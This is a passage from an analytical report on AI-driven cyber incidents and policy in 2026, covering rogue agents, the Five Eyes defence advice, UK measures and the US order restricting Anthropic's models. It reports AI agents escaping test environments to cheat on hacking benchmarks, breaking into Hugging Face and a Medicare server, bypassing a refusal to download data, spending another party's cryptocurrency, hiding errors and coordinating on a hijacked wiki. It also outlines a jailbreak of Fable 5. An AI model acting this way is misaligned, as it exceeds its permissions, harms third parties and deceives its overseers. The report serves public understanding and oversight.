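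In the largest case by reported number of networks, an attacker with little skill reportedly used Claude and DeepSeek to get into more than 600 networks in 55 countries. The figure comes from a weak source, *AI Security Week*, by the anonymous news digest Intelligibberish. If the account is right, it fits RAND's finding that AI agents let beginners do things that used to require training. But criminals were scanning the whole internet for poorly protected systems long before language models existed, so the number of networks alone does not show how much of the damage was due to AI.

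### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data. Three days later, a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, explained that OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of several models together, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. The models were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they got out, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems.

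The models did this to cheat on a test. Some exercises in ExploitGym, the set of hacking problems OpenAI was using, were so hard that the experts who wrote them suspected they were impossible. The models came to the same conclusion, and OpenAI thinks this led them to look for another way to score. They had also turned an internal file-sharing service into a message board, where they exchanged tips on solving the exercises, escaping the test environment and attacking outside systems, according to Fortune's (2026) summary of OpenAI's technical report.

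Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had exploited security flaws and broken out of test environments in the weeks before the breach, and that the company missed some of these warning signs and failed to act on others. The agents had also got into other companies' environments, including a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, but they did not breach Modal's core platform.

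Other developers had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April, according to CTech. Meta made a similar admission. AISI then described agents that had invented identities and tried to get harmful changes accepted into a real open-source project, according to the security company Red Sky Alliance's account of those four weeks.

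In the espionage campaign, AI did work that people had ordered, but in these cases the AI itself decided to break in. The developers had asked for high scores, and OpenAI had asked specifically for high scores at hacking, so the models' hacking is perhaps not surprising. The next case is harder to explain that way because the agent's task had nothing to do with security.

### The Medicare breach

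An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government server five weeks before the Australian Signals Directorate published its notice about Hugging Face. The government still did not know about the break-in when the notice came out.

OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Early on 19 June, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, which administers Medicare, runs the site.

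The agent made the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or log-in details, deleted anything, or left itself a way back in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes these details from OpenAI's e-mail to the agency.

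The known harm was therefore small, but the access was serious because a hostile intruder who could run commands and create files on that server might have done much more than leave a test file. The AI persisted when it could not get the data from one agency, whereas a human researcher would most likely have written to ask for it or used what was public.

Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November make it possible to reconstruct the delay.

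| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of it | 92 |
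| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |

OpenAI failed to notice the breach for up to 54 days, which was a failure of monitoring, and found it only by looking back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took another 29 days to report the breach, which is harder to excuse because it already knew that its agent had entered a foreign government's server. It sent the report to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The government took another nine days to pass the news from Services Australia to the prime minister's office, which is slow but only about a tenth of the total delay.

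Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach while attending the United Nations General Assembly in New York. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell Australia (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), and he complained to its chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese said the government believed "at this stage" that the agent had not accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been affected. It is still unclear what, if anything, the agent did in them.

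OpenAI apologised within days and promised an Australian task force to prevent further incidents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to members of parliament in October.

Albanese had meanwhile ordered a rapid review, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet carried out. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also criticised the government. The government's procedures for cyber incidents worked well for malicious attacks, but officials had not designed them for an event like this one. Officials were slow to consider what the incident meant for policy because they were unsure whether it was anything new. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November.

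The review recommended that the government consider making developers report AI safety incidents within a fixed time. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), it also led the government to weigh a "failure to prevent" offence. Such an offence would address a gap in hacking laws, which generally punish people who meant to break in. OpenAI has said that the breach was unintentional, but under a "failure to prevent" offence, a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone intended it.

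Albanese considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that his government now plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", with legislation to follow in 2027. Such a large response makes more sense as a reaction to the 83 days that passed before OpenAI wrote to anyone in Australia than to the breach itself, in which nobody is known to have lost anything.

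### OpenAI's list of incidents

OpenAI began publishing reports under a new disclosure framework on 16 September, starting with six cases from training and testing. By mid-October, its list had grown to 19. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of the incidents dated from May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later.

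OpenAI labeled two of the four cases added in October "critical". In one, a government website that OpenAI has not named refused a model's request, and the model got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. It wrote several times in its reasoning that this might not be ethical, but continued. In the other, a model looking up public data accessed and changed internal systems.

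In a third case, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to make a payment that its task required. It had questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned". This happened on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September.

OpenAI's automated graders, the AI models that score other models' work during training, did not reliably penalise this behaviour. In the hospital case, the grader marked some of the model's answers wrong and others right. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has argued that this may be how models learn to cheat, because a grader that fails to detect cheating rewards it and makes the model more likely to cheat again. If Bengio is right, the break-ins result partly from how developers train their models, and better network barriers would contain the problem without removing its cause.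 OpenAI says it has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading, and extended its monitoring to all such runs.

The 19 cases on the list are not all break-ins. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that the September cases included models hiding their errors, misusing credentials and moving files online. In the latest case, from 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings.

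OpenAI's disclosures have also been incomplete. Its agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board to share tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI confirmed this only after others had found out, and its leadership had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Independent investigators then identified ten more websites that the agents had used in this way. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* likened that activity to spam rather than hacking.

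OpenAI argued in its defence that the industry had no standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. This argument has some merit, since disclosing such events was voluntary in the United States (Fortune, 2026). The EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but agents chatting on a wiki do not clearly count as either. The Medicare portal case is different because unauthorised entry into a government server is a security breach on any ordinary reading.

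### Why nobody can count AI-assisted attacks

There is no reliable total of AI-assisted attacks, and the partial counts measure things too different to add together. The malware catalogue Malpedia links Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report to 37 labels that the company uses for groups or clusters of activity. That is probably the closest figure to a count of attackers, but it includes only the Anthropic customers whom the company caught. The report covers misuse in general, so some of the 37 may never have broken into anything.

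Public databases depend on what the press covers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classifies news stories as AI incidents or hazards. Its entry on the Hugging Face breach, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), includes an AI-generated summary and a warning not to treat the information as the OECD's official view. A rise in entries could reflect more attacks or just more press coverage of them.

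Disclosure dates can also mislead. Disclosures of rogue agents multiplied between July and October 2026, but many of the events happened in the spring and came to light together because developers started searching old logs after the Hugging Face incident. It is unknown whether agents misbehaved as often in 2025, when the models were weaker and fewer people were looking.

Even investigators with full access to the victim's computers have difficulty determining whether an attacker used AI. Server logs record which commands arrived, when, and from what address, but not whether a person, a simple script or a language model composed them. Very fast activity suggests automation, but not necessarily AI, since hackers have automated their work for decades. Clumsy or oddly tidy code could come from a model or a student programmer. The best evidence is the attacker's conversation with the model, which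 the victim does not have.

The developer of a closed model has a record of how it is used, which is why Anthropic could describe GTG-1002 and OpenAI could find the Medicare breach. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no such record. The known cases therefore mostly involve American closed models, but this does not mean that attackers seldom use other models. As open-weight models catch up with closed ones, the share of AI-assisted attacks that become known could fall while the total number rises.

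Even proof that an attacker used AI would not show how much it contributed. The term "AI-assisted attack" covers both a phishing message polished with a chatbot and the campaign against 30 organisations, so a statistic that counts each as one attack is not very informative. It would be more useful to compare an attack with what the same attacker would have achieved without AI, but logs cannot provide that information.

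Better records would help with some of this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what a report on an agent's misbehaviour should contain, and what information developers and the businesses using agents should keep for investigators. Mandatory reporting of the kind Australia is considering could make such recommendations binding on large developers. It would cover agents like the one that entered the Medicare portal, but not criminals using downloaded models.

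## The Five Eyes warning of June 2026 and the defences it asks for

On 22 June 2026 six senior officials from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned company boards that AI was about to change the attacks their organisations face. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The officials' three-page statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), is advice with no legal force.

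The United States had two signatories, David Imbordino of the National Security Agency and Nick Andersen of CISA, which helps civilian government bodies and companies defend their networks. The others were Stephanie Crowe for Australia, Rajiv Gupta for Canada, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand and Richard Horne for the UK. These four run cyber security centres inside their countries' electronic spying agencies, so they presumably see secret reports about attacks as well as public ones. That makes the warning somewhat more credible, but the agencies published no figures and described no attacks, so outsiders cannot check much of it.

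### What the agencies expected, and from whom

The agencies expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. This is better read as a forecast of how soon much stronger models would arrive, though Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) applied it to the attacks. The agencies also wrote that adversaries were already using AI, and Anthropic had caught the Chinese espionage group nine months earlier.

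On that reading, the forecast has held up well. By December, OpenAI's models could take over Zero Energy, the hardened British test network. Nobody has a reliable count of real attacks, so it is harder to say whether they have changed as much.

The agencies wrote for boards and executives, and described the danger mainly as one to business: interrupted operations, financial crises and lost trust. They named no attacker, mentioning only "malicious actors" and "adversaries", though Computer Weekly connected the warning with fears that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would catch up with American AI. The agencies may have thought names unnecessary, since a company patches its software the same way whoever is attacking.

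The Five Eyes warning also left out AI agents that break in without being told to. Three days before it was published, an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare statistics portal in Australia, and Crowe's agency did not learn of it for months. Most of the defences would work against such an agent too, because they do not depend on the intruder's motives.

The agencies ask the organisations that attackers might target to do nearly all of the work. They also call on "vendors" to act, and they want makers to sell products that are secure by design and by default, for example without a factory password that every customer shares. They make no specific request of AI developers, such as to test models or restrict who can use them.

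### How each defence works

The agencies recommended five practical actions and separately asked for AI to be used for defence. The earlier example of the power company with a faulty remote-access gateway shows where each would interrupt an attack.

The first action is to reduce the attack surface, meaning everything an outsider can reach. The attacker finds the gateway because anyone on the internet can contact it. If the company lets only its own registered laptops connect, most attackers cannot reach the gateway to exploit its flaw. Some systems must be open to the public, such as the Medicare portal, which published statistics. Their owners can still separate them from systems that hold sensitive information.

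Separating networks matters once an attacker is inside. The agencies asked leaders to isolate systems that do not need outside connections. At the power company, this would mean that no computer in the billing office could send commands to the turbines. Engineers usually want readings from the turbines, so some companies install a device that can physically pass data in only one direction. An intruder in the office can then see the readings but cannot use that connection to open a circuit breaker. Companies sometimes undo the separation by accident, for instance by giving a supplier a remote connection for maintenance and forgetting about it.

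Faster patching closes the flaw itself, but it doesn't help against a zero-day, a flaw that has no patch yet. The agencies were most concerned about operational systems with long update cycles. Staff have a good reason to test patches before installing them everywhere. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, Microsoft estimated. A careful company tries a patch on a spare machine, then on a few real ones, then on the rest. It can save time without skipping these tests if it already knows what equipment it owns and patches internet-facing systems first.

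Old systems are a worse problem because their makers have stopped issuing patches, so any new flaw stays open until the owner replaces the equipment. The agencies called such systems "strategic liabilities". AI probably makes them more dangerous, because a model can cheaply study an obscure control program from 2005 that few skilled people would spend weeks on. Replacement is expensive, and industrial equipment can last for decades, so for many owners the realistic choice is to isolate the old equipment.

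Limits on access help stop an intruder from spreading. Strong authentication would help if an attacker who got in through the faulty gateway then tried an engineer's stolen password on a control server, and the server also required a code from a physical key. It would not protect the gateway itself, which skips the password check altogether. Narrow permissions also help. If the attacker takes over a billing clerk's account that can open only the billing system, the attacker has to find another way to the turbines.

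Rehearsing recovery reduces what the attacker gains, though it does not block any step of the attack. A criminal who locks the billing system has much less leverage if the company keeps a copy offline and staff have practised restoring it. Without practice, companies sometimes discover only in an emergency that their copies are incomplete or take a week to load. The agencies wrote, "Breaches will occur," and wanted leaders to be confident that their controls would work during a real incident.

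Finally, defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own systems. This works best for the gateway's maker, which has the source code and can search it before selling the product. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* recommends that organisations use AI to check their own code. The power company rarely has the code of the products it buys, but it can still use a model to look for mistakes in its settings.

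AI can also monitor networks. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, lists spotting unusual activity, flagging phishing emails and summarising incidents among the possible uses. In a joint statement, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, went further and told firms to consider automated defences that can work at a speed comparable to AI-driven attacks. However, such defences need permission to change systems, which creates a new risk. An attacker might mislead them with hidden instructions, or they might shut down something important by mistake. The Five Eyes agencies did not discuss this risk.

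Although the agencies announced a transformed threat, they admitted that their five actions "are not new". The usual advice still applies because exploits written by AI use the same kinds of flaws as exploits written by people, and the same barriers stop them. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance for technical staff published four days before the joint statement, also calls effective security controls the best line of defence.

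A better criticism is that the agencies set no targets. A company that cuts its patching time from 60 days to 50 has followed the advice, but may be no safer. The agencies also didn't explain how a small firm with one IT employee should carry out all of the advice. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes two industry figures who agreed with the warning, though both work for companies that sell security products. One, Graeme Stewart of Check Point, said the problem was too big for any single country and wanted a global coalition to write a best-practice guide.

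### How fast is fast enough?

A target for patching depends on how quickly attackers work. If both times run from the day the maker releases the patch, the exposure window W is:

W = max(0, time to patch − time to exploit)

The "max" means the window is never negative, so a company that installs the patch before anyone has written an exploit has a window of zero.

| Illustrative case | Time to exploit | Time to patch | Exposure window |
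|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| AI speeds up the exploit | 2 days | 30 days | 28 days |
| The company restores the old window | 2 days | 12 days | 10 days |
| The company closes the window | 2 days | 2 days | 0 days |

To stay as safe as before, defenders have to save as many days as attackers do. In this example, AI saves the attacker 18 days, so the company has to cut its patching time by 60%, from 30 days to 12. Further improvements in AI can make little difference to this flaw, because even an instant exploit would add only 2 more days to the window. The rest of the window comes from the company's own patching time.

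Real patching times are close to the example. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in gateways and similar equipment at the edge of their networks. They fully fixed only about 54% of those flaws over the year.

Attackers were often faster than that even before Mythos. In *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), Google's security business Mandiant studied 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023. Attackers exploited 97 of them before a patch existed. Of the other 41, they exploited 12 within a week of the patch and a total of 23 within a month. A company that needed about a month to patch would therefore have been too late for those 23. If AI had cut the time to exploit each flaw to 2 days, the company would have been too late for all 41.

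Those figures are now old, and exploits can take much less time. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos exploited about one in six known flaws within two hours. Systems with flaws like those are exposed for almost the entire time it takes to patch them.

The formula overstates the danger because the first exploit is rarely aimed at every company at once, so most organisations will have some days before they are attacked. It also understates the danger because it treats each flaw separately. By May 2026, newly recorded flaws had risen to about 3.6 times the 2025 level. A team whose weekly patches rise from ten to 36 will fall behind even if it handles each one as quickly as before.

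### Attackers first, defenders later?

The agencies wrote that AI would improve defence "over time" and was already making threats faster and larger. Anthropic's researchers had made a similar forecast in April.

Defenders may have the advantage in the long run because they can search for flaws first. A software maker has the source code and can check it before any customer installs the product, whereas an attacker often has to work from the finished program. Once the maker has fixed a flaw and customers have updated, attackers can no longer use it against them. The search is also now cheap enough for the makers of important software to repeat it with each new AI model.

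There is some evidence for this besides the history of fuzzers. The most encouraging case may be the data-transfer program curl, which people and machines have checked many times. Mythos found only one minor flaw in it, as one would expect if curl were starting to run out of flaws. A stronger model might still find more, and one program is not enough to show this in general.

The argument that attackers gain during the transition is based on how long defenders take to install fixes and replace equipment. Finding flaws with AI is now much faster than fixing them, as the backlog of unpatched Mythos findings showed. Open-weight models are only months behind the most advanced models, while a utility may keep its control equipment for 20 years.

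Attackers can also keep trying after they fail. Suppose a company's defences stop 90% of attempts. A person might give up after a few, but an AI agent that makes 50 independent attempts has a 99.5% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>). Real attempts are not independent, and repeated failures leave signs that a watchful security team can notice. This is one reason monitoring matters so much, and defenders have kept an advantage in detecting attacks. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection.

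Most of this evidence concerns opportunities for attackers rather than damage they have done. As of early July, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had not detected an attack by a fully autonomous AI system, according to *UK Announces AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026). OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, though those agents were not working for an attacker.

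The transition will probably end at different times for different kinds of software. Browsers and phones update themselves within days, so their users benefit quickly when a maker uses AI to find flaws. Hospitals and power companies have to schedule each update, and some of their equipment will never get one, so attackers could keep their advantage there for years. The defenders' long-run advantage is not assured either, because makers must remove flaws faster than they add them, and AI is also helping them write much more code.

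### What Britain did next

Of the five countries, the UK has taken an especially broad set of domestic measures, some of which began before the warning. In April the government invited businesses to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge and promised £90 million to strengthen small and medium-sized firms' defences. Security Minister Dan Jarvis asked AI companies to help build a "national cyber shield", which Computer Weekly described as technology to find and repair software flaws at machine speed. In July the government said the NCSC and the science ministry would develop the shield, with AI agents looking for flaws in old systems and coordinating repairs nationally.

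On 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government also announced that it will expand two pilot schemes in which frontier AI helped to find and fix flaws in government systems. The Cabinet Office credits the pilots with finding more than 1,000 "vulnerabilities" in its summary, but calls them "potential" further down. It does not break them down by severity, so it is hard to tell how much safer the systems are. Still, the pilots are the clearest example of a government following the Five Eyes agencies' recommendation to use AI to search its own systems for flaws before an attacker does.

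Most of the other October pledges are promises to consider something. The government said it would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including against AI systems that evade human oversight. The bill, then in the House of Lords, is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The government also said it would look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. The NCSC and AISI are also working out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments normally plan for.

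These plans go beyond the Five Eyes statement by treating loss of control as a danger to essential services. The Medicare breach had become public less than three weeks earlier, and ministers clearly had it in mind. Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that AI Minister Kanishka Narayan thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that the UK would suffer a major attack similar to Australia's. He also told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". The October measures include no power to enforce this, so it remains a request for now.

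In his speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) acknowledged that domestic measures would have limited effect while developers openly distribute increasingly capable models. He said the prime minister had made AI a central focus of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies.

The next day Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. Egypt Independent's *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), a CNN report, reports his warning that AI was "already supercharging" some threats, especially in cybersecurity. Digital Journal's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) quotes a more balanced sentence, in which he did not say that the attackers were winning: "Today AI is already supercharging the cybersecurity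 contest between attackers and defenders." He worried that AI would make relatively unskilled attackers more capable if governments failed to put effective guardrails around it.

Unlike the Five Eyes agencies, McCallum named the hostile states. He called Russia "aggressor number one", citing a cyber attack on Polish energy infrastructure among other things, and also accused Iran and China. MI5's caseload of threats from states has quadrupled in ten years. But this growth includes arson, sabotage and spying as well as hacking, and much of it happened before AI could have played a large part, so it doesn't measure AI's effect.

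McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, hosted by MI5, which will bring together experts from several bodies to "separate the bluster from the realities" (Khanna, 2026, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*). The centre could be useful because most public evidence about AI-assisted attacks comes from the companies that sell the models, and intelligence agencies can check those companies' claims against their own sources. If the centre keeps its assessments secret, though, they will help ministers more than the businesses that have to decide how much to spend on defences.

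By November, Narayan considered a serious breach "extremely likely" and thought neither the UK's public bodies nor its companies were ready for it, according to Stan (2026), in *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is 'extremely likely'*.

The NCSC's own forecast was more specific. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises it as saying that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. British intelligence analysts normally use "likely" to mean a chance of roughly 55% to 75%. NCSC's *Cyber chief* puts the forecast less cautiously in its headline, which is that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Because the forecast is about known flaws rather than zero-days, infrastructure operators can already start looking for the equipment at risk. The NCSC blames "tech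 on the cheap" for leaving so much of it in use, and wants urgent investment in resilience.

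## The US order restricting Anthropic's models and the dispute over allied access

When the Five Eyes agencies advised company boards on 22 June 2026 to use AI for defence, two of the most capable models for that work had been offline for ten days. The US government, two of whose officials signed the advice, had ordered Anthropic to keep the models from foreigners, and Anthropic had switched them off for everyone. The order lasted only 18 days, but allied governments learned from it that the US could cut off their access to a defensive tool on a Friday evening without warning.

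### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Anyone could use Fable 5, but it came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

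Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a prompting method that bypasses a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. Commerce cited national security but gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

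The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including American defenders.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
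|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce issues the order | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts "certain trusted partners" | No customers | More than 100 US organisations |
| 30 June to 1 July | Commerce lifts the order and Anthropic restores Fable 5 | The general public | US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

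Anthropic argued that the evidence did not justify a recall. When its staff tested the technique, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, found the same flaws, and every model they tried could reproduce the one exploit. If that is right, the Amazon jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get from a Chinese company. But Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own safeguards, and the government may have had other evidence it did not publish. The tests also do not show what attackers could do with Mythos 5, a danger Anthropic took seriously enough to withhold the model from the public.

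The US restored access to Mythos 5 first, even though it was the more dangerous of the two models, probably because the Commerce Department could decide exactly who would use it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, put the number of partners at more than 100, all American.

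Four days later Lutnick lifted the order altogether. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often, including when programmers use Fable 5 to fix their own software.

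### Whether using a model is an export

The US Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, but the breadth of the one to Anthropic is unprecedented.

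Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That concern is reasonable for a model that writes exploits, but it does not clearly justify excluding users such as a Canadian hospital.

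It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and gets a reply, while the weights stay on Anthropic's computers. Commerce said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had it.

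Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that access can gradually give the technology away. In distillation, a foreign company puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. The essay finds the argument weak because the regulations treat finished software more leniently than its source code, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from the software.

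Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the case may never produce a ruling on the question. Until a court or Congress settles it, foreign users of any American AI service face the possibility of a similar order from Commerce.

Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. That dispute may help explain why Anthropic received a legal order, but the government's concern went beyond one company. In the same month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

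### The working lunch at Evian

The G7 summit opened in Evian-les-Bains, France, three days after the order. Before the summit, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney told reporters that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to learn from the episode and diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

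Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, wanted an exemption for British citizens and companies. A US official called exempting another country "completely illogical", since the purpose was to protect American technology. Both details come from Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026), a partisan site's summary of a New York Post report, so they deserve some caution.

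Other delegations raised the matter with Lutnick around the opening dinner on 15 June. They discussed giving selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to diplomats quoted in *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. A country in the scheme could presumably choose which of its banks and utilities to protect first, while a scheme for companies would leave that choice to Washington.

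The leaders met the heads of about a dozen technology companies over lunch on 17 June. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accompanied President Trump. The American guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Marc Benioff of Salesforce, and Demis Hassabis attended for Google DeepMind. The host, President Emmanuel Macron of France, also invited a smaller AI company from each of the other G7 countries. ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* listed them as Mistral (France), Cohere (Canada), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Sakana AI (Japan) and Synthesia (UK).

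Amodei proposed a US-led coalition of democracies. It would set up "structured access" to frontier models, meaning access for approved users on agreed conditions, and a trade framework, excluding China, for chips and critical components. It would also coordinate responses to AI risks in cybersecurity, bioterrorism and intelligence, according to ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*. He urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Hassabis wanted "a U.S.-led standards body" to cooperate closely with other democracies.

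Altman asked for an international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks. He also told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed this remark and those of Amodei and Hassabis. All three companies would benefit from common standards, which could spare them sudden shutdowns and different tests in every country. A chip framework without China would also hold back some of their competitors. The leaders were therefore taking advice on regulation from companies they might regulate, although these interests do not make the proposals bad.

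Carney agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). This is compatible with his warning three days earlier, because a country can accept American leadership on testing and still buy its AI from several suppliers.

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters afterwards that common standards could help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". He did not say how this would work, but countries that adopted the American-led standards could probably expect to keep their access. This would be more predictable than an order issued on a Friday evening. It would also give Washington influence over other countries' AI rules, and the European Union in particular has been unwilling to negotiate its own.

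Trump called the meeting "excellent" and stressed that America was leading China. He said the talks with Anthropic were "going fine", according to *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Macron said it was "a good thing" that US officials recognised the dangers of such models, but called their reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist", as quoted in Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026). The lunch produced nothing binding, though the leaders pledged closer coordination on AI in a written statement the same day.

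### What became of the trusted partners scheme

Macron expected progress on access within weeks, but as of early December 2026 the scheme does not appear to exist in the form the G7 discussed. No public agreement gives any country a right to use American frontier models, and there is no published list of member countries or conditions for joining.

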